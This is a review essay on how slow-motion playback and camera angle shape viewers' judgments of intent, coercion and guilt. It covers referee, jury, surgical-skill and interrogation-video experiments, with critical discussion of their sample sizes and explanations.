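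Larger changes in speed had a clearer effect in the most recent experiments. Schütz, Betsch and Plessner (2026) ran four experiments with 380 participants in total for *The impact of video speed on intention attribution*. In the first three, people watched stick figures commit fouls in football and hockey or attack somebody with an axe or a gun. The same scene lasted between half a second and two seconds, depending on the video speed. Ratings of intent rose steadily as the video slowed in the second, third and fourth experiments. In the second, the effect of speed also depended on how bystanders in the scene reacted. The third added crowd noise, but whether the noise was positive or negative did not affect perceived intent.

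Viewers of a real tackle in slow motion can try to work out how long it originally took, but a stick-figure cartoon has no original duration unless the experimenter supplies one. A viewer may therefore reasonably take a slower cartoon to show a slower attack, which would give the attacker more time to reconsider. This makes the fourth experiment more important, because its 97 participants watched real sports footage and the trend was still there.

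### Why the results disagree

The table includes the original experiments for comparison. It also includes *Slow motion bias* (Hüttner, Sperl and Schroeger, 2023), a registered report, which means the journal reviewed the study's plan in advance.

| Study | Viewers | Speeds | Clips | Outcome | Result in slow motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caruso and colleagues (2016) | Members of the public | Normal; slowed by a factor of 2.25 for the shooting | One shooting, one American football tackle | Intent, murder verdict | More intent, more first-degree verdicts |
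| Spitz and colleagues, 2017 experiment | Referees at three levels of expertise | Normal and slow | Staged fouls and non-fouls | Foul, card | More accurate on fouls, no change in accuracy on cards |
| Spitz and colleagues, 2018 experiment | 88 elite referees | Normal; factor of 4 | 60 real tackles | Card | Harsher cards, no significant change in accuracy |
| Mather and Breivik | 80 elite officials | Normal; factor of 4 | 60 real incidents | Deliberate or not, contact, punishment | No overall rise in intent; wider gap between yellow-card and red-card incidents |
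| Hüttner and colleagues | 102 adults (40 in the planned analysis) | Normal; factors of 2 and 4 | Four basketball fouls | Intent from 0 to 10 | Higher at a factor of 4, no reliable change at 2 |
| Italian bus experiment (2024) | 300 adults | 0.88 to 1.12 times normal | One assault | Accountability, intent and other ratings from 0 to 10 | No overall change in accountability or intent |
| Schütz and colleagues | 380 people in four experiments | Scenes lasting 0.5 to 2 seconds in the first three | Animated fouls and attacks; real sport in the fourth | Intent | Higher with slower video in three of the four |

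The most puzzling disagreement is between the two large football experiments. Both tested elite officials with 60 real incidents at quarter speed, so expertise, the number of clips and playback speed can't explain it. The difference in the outcomes they measured explains only part of it. If slow motion made tackles look more dangerous but not more deliberate, the Belgian referees would give harsher cards while the English officials would see no extra intent. But the English officials also chose punishments, and those did not become harsher overall.

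Viewing time is a more plausible explanation. The Belgian referees had twelve seconds to watch a tackle in slow motion and three seconds at normal speed, while the English officials had the same time at both speeds. If watching a painful collision for longer makes it seem worse, the effect should appear in the Belgian experiment and shrink in the English one, which is roughly what happened. The missing run-up in the English clips could also have contributed. Spitz and colleagues recommend equalising viewing time. Letting the normal-speed group watch a three-second tackle four times would do that without shortening the slow version.

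Expertise may help explain why the public saw more intent in slow motion and the English officials did not. Bauch, Leyhr and colleagues (2026), in *Penalty kick or not*, asked professional referees, coaches and players in Germany to judge handballs, a kind of offence in which intent often matters. The referees matched UEFA's rulings 84.0% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the coaches and 67.5% for the players, who judged a smaller selection of the same incidents. Referees tended to base their decisions on whether the arm was in a natural position, while coaches and players put more weight on whether the player could have avoided the ball and on the impact of the handball.

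That difference suggests how training could protect against the slow-motion effect. Slow motion appears to give a player more time to avoid the ball, but it doesn't change the position of his arm. Officials who have learned to look for physical signs might therefore be less affected than people who judge by a general sense of what the player could have done. This remains a guess, because Bauch and colleagues gave everyone slow-motion replays and did not compare speeds. Only one of the experiments in the table asked experts directly about intent, so there is little support for the idea that experts are immune.

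The number of clips also matters, because in the English experiment slow motion seemed to raise judgments for some incidents and lower them for others. It may strengthen whatever impression viewers already have. That would fit the red-card incidents, and it would also fit the shooting, which most people judged intentional even at normal speed. But it does not explain why ordinary fouls also tended to look worse, and the Belgian team found no reliable difference between mild and serious tackles. Their model allowed the effect of speed to vary between tackles and still showed a clear average shift towards harsher cards, so the small number of clips in other experiments is no reason to dismiss the effect altogether.

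The size of the speed change probably explains the bus result. Hüttner and colleagues found a reliable rise in perceived intent only when they slowed the fouls by a factor of 4, but a factor of 2.25 was enough for the shooting. There is no known threshold below which slowing footage is harmless, and if one exists, it may differ from one event to another. When footage is slowed a lot, the evidence mostly suggests that ordinary viewers perceive more intent. For experts, it supports only the narrower claim that slow motion can change the punishment they choose, at least when it also gives them longer to look.

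## Why would playback speed change judgments of intent?

The conflicting results are hard to interpret partly because it isn't clear how slow motion affects a viewer's judgment. Caruso and colleagues proposed that viewers feel the actor had more time to act. Viewers could be overestimating the number of seconds, or the action could seem unhurried even when they know its true duration. Showing them the correct duration would fix a wrong estimate but might not change how unhurried the action seems. Other explanations don't depend on how much time the actor seems to have had. Viewers may get used to slowed movement, or they may attribute more of a mind to things that move at a human pace.

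### Working backwards from the clip to the event

Anyone who knows how long a slowed clip lasts, and by how much the editor slowed it, can work out how long the event took:

original duration = clip duration ÷ slow-motion factor

Suppose a basketball player takes 4 seconds to throw a ball, and an editor slows the film by a factor of 4, so the clip lasts 16 seconds. A viewer who knows the factor can divide 16 by 4 to get the correct time. A viewer who doesn't know it has to guess. If the guess is 2.7, the viewer will estimate that the throw took 16 ÷ 2.7, or about 6 seconds, which is two more than the player actually had. The viewer may also misjudge the length of the clip. Someone who thinks it lasted 11 seconds and guesses a factor of 2.7 will still estimate about 4 seconds, because the two errors cancel out.

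Sperl, Hüttner and Schroeger (2021), in *Why Do Actions in Slow Motion Appear to Last Longer?*, asked 239 people how long various sports actions had originally taken. The slower the clip, the longer the estimates. The overestimation disappeared when the researchers told viewers the playback speed, which suggests that viewers had underestimated how much the clips were slowed. *The impact of video speed on the estimation of time duration* also found that viewers overestimated the duration of slow-motion actions, in three experiments with 309 people. In recent experiments by Schütz and colleagues, estimates of duration and ratings of intent both rose as the video slowed, but this does not show that the longer estimates caused the higher ratings of intent.

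Steinhof and colleagues tested whether viewers do this arithmetic. They filmed a woman tipping dice out of a cup, pouring tea and lighting candles. Their 177 participants saw the scenes at normal speed, slowed by a factor of 2.3, and sped up by the same factor (time lapse). Participants learned only after each viewing whether to estimate the playback speed, the length of the clip or the original duration of the scene. The table gives their average answers.

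| | Slow motion | Normal speed | Time lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| True change in speed | Slowed 2.3 times | None | Sped up 2.3 times |
| Estimated change in speed | Slowed about 1.7 times | Almost none | Sped up about 1.8 times |
| Estimated clip length, as a share of the true length | 61% | 74% | 103% |
| Estimated original duration, as a share of the true duration | 134% | 83% | 78% |

Viewers who watched an action in slow motion overestimated its original duration by about a third, while those who watched at normal speed underestimated it. Experiments on intent compare these two groups, and on these figures the slow-motion group's estimates were about 60% longer than the normal-speed group's.

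Viewers' errors about speed and clip length do not explain that difference, however. In slow motion, viewers underestimated how much the clip had been slowed, which should have made their estimates of the original duration too long. They also thought the clip was much shorter than it was, which should have made those estimates too short. When Steinhof and colleagues calculated the original duration from viewers' own estimates of speed and clip length, the errors cancelled out, and the result was within about a tenth of a second of the truth on average. Yet viewers' direct estimates of the original duration were about two seconds longer than the calculated duration. At normal speed and in time lapse, the calculated durations were within about a third of a second of the direct estimates.

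Viewers' estimates fit the formula except in slow motion, the one condition it was supposed to explain. Sperl's *From slow motion to time lapse* attributes the distorted sense of duration to a mistaken "mental backwards calculation" from misjudged speed and misjudged clip length. But in this experiment, that calculation would have given slow-motion viewers roughly the right answer. Steinhof and colleagues suggest that these viewers may have overcompensated, but this mostly describes the discrepancy rather than explaining it.

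Some evidence does fit what Sperl and colleagues would expect. In slow motion, people who thought the clip was running faster also tended to give longer estimates of the original duration. But the correlation was weak (*r* = 0.21), and it was the only significant one of twelve between estimated speed and estimated duration.

### The feeling that the actor had time

Hüttner and colleagues tested whether telling viewers the playback speed, which lets them correct their estimate of how long an event lasted, also corrects their judgment of intent. They took four fouls from an American college basketball game, lasting between 2.6 and 8 seconds, and showed each one at normal, half and quarter speed. Every participant saw all twelve clips in random order. After watching a clip twice, they rated from 0 to 10 how intentional the foul was and how much time the player had to plan it, which was the measure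 of felt time. Only one of the two groups saw a label with the playback speed before and during each clip.

In a second round, all participants watched the clips again without labels. Half estimated how many seconds each action had originally taken, and the other half guessed the slow-motion factor.

The planned analysis covered 40 people. Because the effect on intent was smaller than the researchers had assumed, they also analysed a larger sample of 102 that included those 40. In the full sample, intent ratings were 0.28 standard deviations higher at quarter speed than at normal speed (*d* = 0.28, *p* = 0.014). If the changes in ratings were roughly normally distributed, about 61% of viewers rated the fouls as more intentional at quarter speed and 39% as less. Half speed made no reliable difference (*d* = 0.08). The quarter-speed effect was larger among the planned 40 (*d* = 0.48), which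 implies an effect of only about 0.15 among the 62 people added later. The full-sample estimate is therefore safer to rely on.

In both samples, intent ratings rose about as much with the label as without it. If this rise came from misjudging how many seconds had passed, the label should have removed it, because the label gives the number to divide by. In the full sample, people who saw the label gave lower intent ratings overall, but the reduction was similar at every speed, including normal speed, so the label was not correcting for slow motion. It may have made people more cautious in general, or the two groups may have differed by chance, since the planned analysis showed no such reduction.

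The individual ratings are consistent with this. People who felt that the players had more time also rated the fouls as more intentional (*r* = 0.57). But among the 52 people who estimated durations in seconds, those who overestimated more did not see more intent (*r* = −0.15, *p* = 0.28). The 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.41 to 0.13, so a strong positive link is very unlikely. Viewers also guessed the slow-motion factor fairly accurately at quarter speed, the only speed at which ratings of intent reliably rose.

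Hüttner and colleagues suggest that people may process time in two partly separate ways. One gives an estimate in seconds, which people can correct if they know the playback speed. The other gives a sense of how much time there was to act, which matters more for judging intent and doesn't change when people know the speed. This fits the 2016 clock experiment, in which knowing the real duration did not fully remove the effect of slow motion.

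The evidence for felt time is weaker than the correlation of 0.57 makes it look. Participants rated intent and planning time together, on identical scales, so they may have tried to keep their answers consistent. The researchers also averaged each person's ratings before correlating them. Some people tend to give higher ratings than others whatever the question, which would produce a correlation even if felt time had no influence on intent. Participants gave their estimates in seconds later and in a different format, so neither problem would have inflated the correlation between those estimates and intent. Researchers could compare the two measures more fairly by asking different people about intent and about time, or at least by separating the questions.

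The experiment was also too small to show that the label had no effect on the rise. With groups of 46 and 56, the margin of error on the difference between their slow-motion effects is roughly 0.4 standard deviations, larger than the whole effect. The label could therefore have removed much of the rise without the researchers detecting it. The result does count against the idea that miscalculated seconds are the main cause, but mostly because the correlations and the clock experiment also count against it.

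Slow motion might instead have raised the ratings by showing more detail. Participants did spot the fouls more often in slow motion than at normal speed, but about equally often at half and quarter speed. Intent ratings still rose between those two speeds, so easier detection cannot explain that rise. Frame rate is harder to rule out as a cause. The quarter-speed clips, which received the highest intent ratings, ran at 15 frames per second and were jerkier than the others, which ran at 30.

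An action shown in slow motion can feel unhurried even to someone who knows it was quick. Hüttner and colleagues cite an argument by Schmidl (2021) that people watch slow motion as if it were the real world. The viewer has time to think of things the actor could have done instead, such as pulling back an arm or turning away. The viewer then assumes the actor had those options too, although the actor had a quarter of the time and was busy moving. If this is right, telling the viewer the real duration would not help much, because the options have already come to mind.

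It would also mean that longer viewing contributes to the effect, which would fit the contrast between the Belgian and English football experiments. Steinhof and colleagues note that the 2016 experiments ruled out longer viewing as the sole cause of the rise in perceived intent, so it could still be one of several causes.

More time does not always make an action look more intentional, though. In *(Un)intentionality bias in action observation revisited*, Tidoni, Merritt and colleagues showed people clips of a hand with one finger strapped to a button. They told viewers that the person sometimes pressed the button and that a device sometimes pulled the finger down, but an experimenter moved the button in every clip. The hand lay still for 0.1 to 2.5 seconds before the finger moved, which varied how much time the person seemed to have to decide.

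Among the 41 participants analyzed, a longer wait did not increase the share of movements they called intentional. When the finger was bent, as if to press, the share fell from 72% after a wait of 0.4 seconds to 60% after about 1.7 seconds. Posture mattered far more than timing. Participants called the movement intentional about two-thirds of the time when the finger was bent and about a quarter of the time when it was straight.

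In this study, the finger always moved at the same speed and the question was whether a person or a machine had moved it, so it did not test slow motion. Still, the result is a problem for any simple rule that more time means more intent. Tidoni and colleagues think viewers consider whether the posture and timing fit the apparent goal. A pause before pressing a button may look odd, while a pause before a punch may look like taking aim. Extra time may raise perceived intent only when the viewer can imagine the actor using it to plan.

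### Getting used to slowed movement

People adapt to the playback speed they have just been watching. George Mather's research group found that after people watched 30 seconds of slow motion, with five-second top-ups during the test, further slow-motion clips looked more natural to them. As Steinhof and colleagues describe the experiments, people who had adapted to slow motion then saw other clips as too fast, and people who had adapted to time lapse saw them as too slow.

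In the University of Lincoln's *Carusoa, Burns & Converse (2016)*, a commentary on the slow-motion experiments, Mather's group argues that after several slow replays, the movement starts to look normal to jurors, so they no longer allow for the slowing and may conclude that the defendant took longer to assess the situation and decide. The group therefore recommends keeping slow-motion viewing short and avoiding repeats. This is a reasonable inference from the adaptation experiments, but they measured how natural the speed looked, not how intentional the action seemed. The commentary also credits Caruso and colleagues with showing that adaptation to slow motion lengthens perceived time, although the abstract it quotes doesn't mention adaptation.

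Adaptation probably cannot explain the original effect. Viewers saw more intent after watching a slowed clip of the shooting that lasted just over 11 seconds, well short of the 30 seconds of exposure in Mather's experiments. Adaptation could more plausibly make the effect grow with repeated viewing, as it might have done in the Lewis trial. An experiment could test this by showing some viewers 30 seconds of unrelated slow motion before the crucial clip.

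Adaptation can also happen quickly. Kashiwakura and Motoyoshi (2017), in *Relative Time Compression for Slow-Motion Stimuli through Rapid Recalibration*, asked people whether film clips seemed to last longer or shorter than normal-speed comparison clips. Quarter-speed clips seemed shorter than still images shown for the same time. This difference disappeared when a plain white disc replaced the comparison clips, which suggests that the difference depended on repeatedly seeing movement.

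Steinhof's participants also thought slowed clips were much shorter than they were. This makes it unlikely that viewers see more intent simply because a slow clip feels long. They seem to experience the clip as fairly short and still conclude that the person had plenty of time.

### Movement at a human pace

Another explanation involves how fast something moves compared with a person. In 2007, Morewedge, Preston and Wegner reported that people attribute more mind to things that move at about human speed than to faster or slower things, which they called the timescale bias. They found it with people, animals, robots and animations. For example, people credited dogs and cats, which move at roughly human speed, with more mental capacity than turtles or hummingbirds.

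This may mean that moderate slowing raises perceived intent for fast actions and lowers it for slow ones. Violent actions are usually fast, and a punch at quarter speed may look more like an ordinary deliberate movement, such as reaching carefully for a cup. But slowing a man who walks at a normal pace makes him move more slowly than people do, so viewers should see less of a mind in him, which is the opposite of the slow-motion effect. Extreme slowing would lower perceived intent for both kinds of action. Hüttner and colleagues likewise warn that very slow movement stops looking human and that viewers may then no longer see the person as acting intentionally.

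This explanation is speculative but easy to test. An experimenter could slow a punch and a stroll by the same factors and see whether the ratings of intent diverge. The slow-motion experiments have mostly used shootings, tackles and assaults, so they cannot distinguish this explanation from one based on perceived time.

There is also some doubt about whether the timescale bias measures perceived mind or just liking. Hernandez, Preston and Hepler (2014), in *Timescale Halo*, suspected that people better like those who move at a normal pace, which would create a halo effect, where a good overall impression of somebody raises ratings of their other qualities. The original research had asked mainly about desirable mental qualities, such as intelligence, so participants could have given higher ratings because they liked the person more.

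To separate the two, Hernandez and colleagues showed 96 students videos of pedestrians who were actually walking at about 1, 3 or 5 miles an hour, with no change in playback speed. The students rated each pedestrian from 1 to 7 on eight positive traits, such as being clever or compassionate, and eight negative ones, such as being deceptive or scheming. Scheming requires at least as much mind as being helpful, so if people see more mind at a normal pace, both kinds of rating should be highest at that pace.

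Only the positive ratings were highest for pedestrians walking at a normal pace, averaging 4.59, compared with 4.24 for slow walkers and 4.12 for fast ones. Negative ratings were lowest at the normal pace, averaging 3.92, compared with 4.21 for slow walkers and 4.46 for fast ones. General liking statistically accounted for about 63% of the link between unusual pace and negative traits, and about 22% of the link with positive traits. Hernandez and colleagues studied only human walkers, so the original explanation may still hold for animals and animations.

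The halo finding suggests another way slow motion could lead to harsher judgments. If slowed movement looks strange, viewers may like the actor less and punish him more without first concluding that he had time to plan. Once they blame him, they may also call the act deliberate, as in the "blame-first" model. But people can infer something about a person from how slowly he walks down a busy street that they can't infer from slowed footage, and viewers usually know that the editor set the speed. The halo effect may therefore be weaker for playback speed, if it occurs at all.

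### What faster playback does

Much less is known about how sped-up footage affects judgments of intent, although people often speed up long recordings to save time. The evidence on duration suggests that speeding footage up does not simply reverse the effect of slowing it down. In Steinhof's experiment, slow motion raised estimates of the original duration by about 51 percentage points compared with normal speed, while time lapse lowered them by about 4, which was not statistically significant. When participants showed the duration by holding down the space bar instead of giving a number, the changes were 41 and 9 points, and the smaller change was significant.

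The closest evidence on intent comes from cartoons. Morales-Bader and colleagues compared how people described stick figures shown at about 10 frames per second and at about 26, which made the figures move much faster. They scored each description for intentionality from 0 to 5. At the higher speed, the average score fell from 1.48 to 0.54 for random movement, but only from 2.40 to 2.14 for movement that seemed directed at a goal. The share of participants who used human words for the figures also fell, from 76% to 44%. The two speeds came from separate experiments, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The results at least fit the timescale bias, since the fast figures moved at an unnatural pace.

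Fast playback can make a real person's performance look better. In *The Effect of Video Playback Speed on Surgeon Technical Skill Perception*, Kelly, Petersen and colleagues (2019) showed videos of five obvious experts and five obvious novices doing a training exercise for keyhole surgery, at speeds from 0.4 to 3.6 times normal. Forty online raters without surgical training scored each version from 4 to 20. On average, doubling the normal speed added about 1.8 points to an expert's score and 0.6 to a novice's, although the experts' scores levelled off at around 2.4 times normal.

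Raters gave faster videos higher scores for efficiency, which a faster video might reasonably seem to show, but also for depth perception, use of both hands and care with tissue. In a separate test, other raters could generally tell when a video's speed had been changed. People may therefore recognise that a video is too fast and still be impressed by the performance.

Kelly, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Video Playback Speed on Perception of Technical Skill*, repeated the test with the first minute of 56 real robotic operations. Doubling the speed again raised ratings, but only by about 0.2 points on a scale from 5 to 25 for the surgeons with the best earlier ratings and 0.3 for those with the lowest. At the fastest speed the two groups looked almost equally skilled, whereas in the training videos faster playback had widened the gap between experts and novices. The researchers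 suggest that a novice's obvious mistakes remain visible at high speed while a good surgeon's small ones disappear. They sped up the videos by removing frames, so some evidence of those mistakes may have been missing from the footage.

Apparent skill can affect judgments of intent. In Malle and Nelson's darts study, people were more willing to call a difficult throw intentional when the thrower seemed able to repeat it. Fast playback could therefore make a result look more intentional by making the person look more skilful. It could also make the result look less intentional, because the person might seem to have had less time to think or the movement might look less human. Cutting out a hesitation might make an action look more decisive or more like a reflex. None of these experiments showed viewers a real person's action at two or three times normal speed and asked whether the person meant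 it, so the direction of any effect is unknown.

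## How does the camera's direction change judgments of an interrogation?

A suspect who confesses to the police may have chosen to tell the truth or may have given in to pressure from the interrogator. American courts accept only voluntary confessions as evidence, which excludes those the police obtained by threatening punishment or promising leniency. The judge usually decides whether a confession was voluntary, and in some places the jurors then decide again.

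Police forces began recording interrogations on video in the 1980s, and supporters hoped this would let judges and jurors see how officers had behaved. In the United States and many other countries, the camera usually stood behind the interrogator and pointed at the suspect. A long series of experiments suggests that this position makes a confession look more voluntary than it does from other angles.

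### One confession, three recordings

In *Videotaped Confessions*, Lassiter and Irvine (1986) staged an interrogation in which a detective accuses a woman of shoplifting. She denies it at first but confesses after repeated questioning. Three cameras recorded the scene at once. The suspect-focus recording showed the woman from the front, with only the back of the detective's head and one shoulder visible. The interrogator-focus recording reversed this, and the equal-focus recording showed both people from the side. Twenty-four students each watched one recording, eight per recording, and rated how much the detective had coerced her.

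The suspect-focus group perceived a small degree of coercion, the equal-focus group a moderate degree and the interrogator-focus group a large one, although all three heard the same words. The students were about equally confident whichever recording they saw, so reluctance to commit themselves doesn't fully explain the judgments of those who could barely see the suspect. The more the recording focused on the suspect, the more they attributed her behaviour to her character.

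The camera's direction matters in court because it shifts how people explain a confession. A confession the suspect made voluntarily is strong evidence of guilt, but one that came mainly from the detective's pressure may show only that he was persistent. Innocent people do confess, and Kassin et al. (2025) review research on the police tactics that lead them to do so. False confessions are harder to catch when a recording makes those tactics less noticeable.

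Another group read a transcript instead of watching the video. *Videotaped Interrogations and Confessions* (Lassiter, Geers, et al., 2002) later reported that the readers' judgments came closest to those of the interrogator-focus group. This suggests that the words alone sounded fairly coercive and that pointing the camera at the suspect concealed this. In later experiments with different interrogations, however, people who read a transcript or listened to the audio agreed most closely with equal-focus viewers. Jones et al. (2018), from another research group, mention only the later pattern in their summary of the field.

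The difference matters because Lassiter's group uses transcripts and sound recordings as the neutral standard when it calls suspect-focus video biased. The camera can't influence people who read a transcript, but their judgments may also be wrong, because they can't hear a raised voice or see a detective lean across the table.

The first experiment was also very small, with eight people per group. In two later experiments by the same researchers, suspect-focus and interrogator-focus ratings differed by between 0.5 and 0.6 standard deviations. An experiment with only eight people per group would detect a difference of that size less than one time in five. Lassiter and Irvine may have used unusually effective recordings or been lucky. Either way, the case for a camera perspective bias depends on the research that followed.

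### Deliberation, warnings and a judge who wanted reasons

A second study, in 1992, found the same pattern with staged confessions to rape, burglary and drug trafficking. In *Further Evidence of a Robust Point-of-View Bias in Videotaped Confessions*, Lassiter, Beers and colleagues (2002) then tried four ways to remove it.

The researchers first tested deliberation, since real jurors talk to each other before they decide. They divided 362 students into 69 small groups and gave each group a confession on video, on audiotape or in writing. The groups discussed whether the confession was voluntary for as long as they liked, and then each student filled in a questionnaire alone. Groups that saw the suspect-focus recording still rated the confession as more voluntary than groups that saw the interrogator-focus one, though the difference was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.05). An informal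 check of the discussions found no mention of the camera. All the groups deliberated, so the experiment can't show whether discussion made the bias smaller.

In the second experiment, 104 students read the testimony of four witnesses and watched a confession to burglary. Beforehand, the experimenter warned half of them that the camera angle could affect their judgments and told them not to let it. On a scale from 3 to 27, students who saw the video focused on the suspect rated the confession's voluntariness at 19.5 on average, compared with 16.7 for those who saw it focused on the interrogator. The warning made no detectable difference.

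In the third experiment, half of the 87 students had to press a button whenever the suspect or the detective said or did something important, which was meant to draw their attention to the content instead. They took the task seriously, but the camera affected them as much as it affected the other students (19.2 against 16.4 across both groups).

The fourth study replaced the five-minute scripts with a half-hour re-creation of the real interrogation of Bradley Page, a college student whose girlfriend, Bibi Lee, had been killed. According to Elliot Aronson, a psychologist who testified at the trial, detectives falsely told Page that somebody had seen him near her grave and that his fingerprints were on the murder weapon. They then suggested that he close his eyes and imagine how he might have killed her, if he had. He did, and two hours later he was astonished to learn that the police considered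 this a confession. A court convicted him of manslaughter. The 86 students who watched the re-creation rated the confession least voluntary when the camera showed the detective, more voluntary when it showed both men, and most voluntary when it showed Page. The sentences they thought he should get increased in the same order.

Guilt ratings moved in the same direction in all four experiments, but less reliably. Only the warning experiment produced a difference that would be significant in an ordinary two-sided test.

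*Accountability and the Camera Perspective Bias in Videotaped Confessions* (Lassiter, Munhall and colleagues, 2001) tested whether the camera's direction swayed students because they were careless when nothing depended on their answers. The researchers told about half of 63 students that they would have to explain their decision to a local judge, and booked appointments for them. These students believed it and wrote down the details. They worked harder, citing an average of 4.3 pieces of information from the interrogation, compared with 2.8 among students who expected their answers to stay private. But 73% of the accountable students who saw the suspect-focus version of Page's confession called it voluntary, compared with 41% of those who saw the equal-focus version. Among the other students, the figures were 76% and 43%.

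Lassiter, Munhall and colleagues (2005), in *Attributional Complexity and the Camera Perspective Bias in Videotaped Confessions*, measured how complex 91 students' explanations of other people's behaviour tended to be. The camera influenced students with more and less complex explanations to a similar degree, so explaining behaviour in complex ways didn't protect them either. Those with more complex explanations were more inclined to call Page's confession voluntary whichever version they saw.

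The most realistic test showed the confession as part of a trial. For *Videotaped Interrogations and Confessions*, the researchers filmed a condensed version of Page's trial, lasting about three hours, in a real courtroom with a retired judge, practising lawyers and six witnesses. Of the 205 people who watched it, 73 were adults eligible for jury service and the rest were students. Among those who saw the suspect-focus confession, 31% voted guilty, compared with 15% of those who saw the equal-focus one. The adults and the students responded alike.

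The table collects the experiments for which average ratings or percentages can be compared, including one on credibility that the next part describes.

| What the experiment added | Viewers | Views compared | How voluntary the confession seemed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning about the camera | 104 students | Suspect, interrogator | 19.5 against 16.7 (scale from 3 to 27) |
| A button to press | 87 students | Suspect, interrogator | 19.2 against 16.4 |
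| Questions about credibility | 138 students | Suspect, equal | 19.0 against 17.1 |
| A meeting with a judge | 63 students | Suspect, equal | 75% against 42% called it voluntary |
| A test of explanatory style | 91 students | Suspect, equal | 64% against 45% |
| A full trial | 205 adults and students | Suspect, equal | 31% against 16% |

The results all show a bias in the same direction, but in the last three rows the gap shrinks from 33 points to 19 to 15 as the samples grow. Small experiments often exaggerate an effect by chance, so the trial, with its larger sample, gives a better estimate of the bias. A 15-point change is still large for a defendant whose conviction depends on a confession.

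Lassiter and colleagues conclude that the bias is very hard to remove. Their evidence firmly supports a weaker claim, that the bias is still there after people deliberate, hear a warning or prepare to face a judge. The experiments were too small to show whether those measures reduce the bias, and they could have missed a substantial reduction. In the warning experiment, the bias was only 2.8 points, while the reported statistics imply a margin of error of about 4.4 points on any change the warning made to it. In the accountability experiment, which had about 16 people in each of its four groups, the margin was around 46 percentage points.

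Judges and police interrogators are not immune to the bias either, according to *Can a jury believe what it sees*, an opinion piece by the evidence law professor Mnookin about the FBI's decision to start recording interrogations. In the football experiments, by contrast, elite officials saw no more intent overall when clips were slowed. Practice and feedback may explain the difference, since referees judge thousands of tackles and regularly hear from assessors when they are wrong, while a judge who admits a coerced confession may never learn that it was coerced.

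Actors performed the confessions in nearly all of these experiments. Lassiter, Ware and colleagues (2009) therefore used police recordings of real suspects in the two experiments of *Evidence of the Camera Perspective Bias in Authentic Videotaped Interrogations*, and found the bias again. In the second, they edited an equal-focus recording into suspect-focus and interrogator-focus versions. Editing can enlarge or hide part of a picture but cannot show a face from an angle that no camera recorded, so the suspect-focus version could not have contained new evidence about the suspect.

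### Why the person in view seems responsible

Lassiter's group favours an explanation called illusory causation, which is the tendency to give more causal responsibility to whoever is visually prominent, whatever that person did. Taylor and Fiske tested this in 1975, before the research on confessions, by seating people in different places around two others who were having a casual conversation. Although the observers all watched the same conversation, they rated whichever speaker they had been facing as having had more influence on it. If the same tendency applies to interrogations, a viewer who looks mostly at the suspect will think the confession was mostly the suspect's doing.

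In *Criminal Confessions on Videotape*, Lassiter, Munhall and colleagues (2001) found that focusing the camera on the suspect made a confession seem more voluntary but not more believable. This is evidence against a rival explanation, that viewers may think a suspect whose face is visible looks more honest, and then reason that an honest confession was probably given freely. The study asked 138 students to rate both voluntariness and credibility. Those who saw the suspect-focus version of Page's confession rated it as more voluntary by about a third of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.35). Average credibility was 14.2 for suspect focus and 14.6 for equal focus, again on a scale from 3 to 27, and the two ratings were only weakly correlated (*r* = 0.12).

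Viewers were more likely to say that Page had spoken freely, but no more likely to believe him. So his perceived honesty probably doesn't explain the camera's effect on judgments of voluntariness, at least with this tape. The combination would also be odd for a jury, because even a voluntary confession shouldn't count for much against Page if jurors don't believe it.

Work by Lassiter's group suggested that the bias arises when viewers first take in the scene. Researchers had earlier explained illusory causation through memory, arguing that people remember more about the person they watched and so give that person more of the credit or blame.

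Three experiments in *Camera perspective bias in videotaped confessions* (2006) tested this second idea by interfering with what viewers could take in. Participants first saw a photograph of the suspect's apparent victim. While watching the confession, some had to keep picturing the victim's face, and others had to rehearse an eight-digit number. Imagining a face uses some of the same mental resources as seeing one, while rehearsing digits occupies the mind but leaves vision largely free. Picturing the victim disrupted the bias. Rehearsing the number did not, though it should have if the bias came from faulty reasoning about the confession.

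This fits the accountability experiment, in which extra effort did not help. Someone who has already taken in the scene with the suspect at its centre can think about it for a long time without noticing that they paid too little attention to the detective. It also resembles the clock experiment on slow motion, in which knowing the real duration reduced the effect but did not remove it. However, I don't think the imagery result is conclusive, because picturing a murdered or assaulted person may be more upsetting and absorbing than repeating a number, so the two tasks may have differed in more than their use of vision.

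A suspect-focus recording also hides the detective's expression, and a viewer who never sees him glare has less reason to suspect pressure. Part of the difference in judgments between recordings may therefore come from missing evidence rather than misplaced attention. Making both people equally prominent may be enough to correct misplaced attention, but supplying the missing evidence requires showing both faces clearly, which a side view does only in part.

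### Where to point the camera, and what to tell the jury

Lassiter recommends recording the whole interrogation with equal focus on the suspect and the interrogator, according to the National Science Foundation's *Camera angle of an interrogation video can actually influence viewers, research finds* (2015). If the only video focuses on the suspect, the court should listen to the audio or read a transcript instead.

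New Zealand adopted equal-focus recording as national policy in the early 1990s. One of its planners wrote to Lassiter's group that they had chosen side views of both the officer and the suspect after reading the group's early work, knowing that parts of Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom did otherwise. The policy rested on the 1986 experiment, which had only eight students per recording and was weak evidence for a national rule. But the rule cost little to adopt, and later results have mostly supported it.

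The evidence suggests that seeing a suspect's face does little to help jurors tell whether a confession is true. Lassiter and Munhall's accountability paper cites research showing that untrained people are poor at detecting lies, and an experiment in which people who had studied police training videos became less accurate and more confident. *Preliminary Research for Bias in the Fact Finding Process* (Yamasaki, Yamada and Ibusuki, 2017) describes another experiment, in which police officers and students were both better at telling true confessions from false ones when they heard them than when they watched them.

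If the bias depends on who stands out, it could return even with equal framing whenever something else makes the suspect conspicuous. The most worrying case is a suspect whose race differs from that of the interrogator and most of the jurors, since a side-on camera would not correct for this. *Camera point-of-view exacerbates racial bias in viewers of police use of force*, a related study of use-of-force videos, reports that viewpoint and the citizen's skin tone affect judgments together. Those viewers were judging how fairly the police had behaved, so the result does not carry over directly to confessions.

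Lassiter's group has gone further and suggested pointing the camera at the interrogator, because pressure is easiest to see from the suspect's point of view. They showed the Page trial to 42 adults, with either the equal-focus or the interrogator-focus confession, and let them deliberate for up to 45 minutes. The conviction rate was 35 percentage points lower with the interrogator-focus version. However, the significance test treated the 42 verdicts as independent, although people who have just argued a case together tend to end up agreeing, so the real uncertainty is larger than reported. The group's earlier deliberation experiment avoided this problem by analysing groups instead of individuals.

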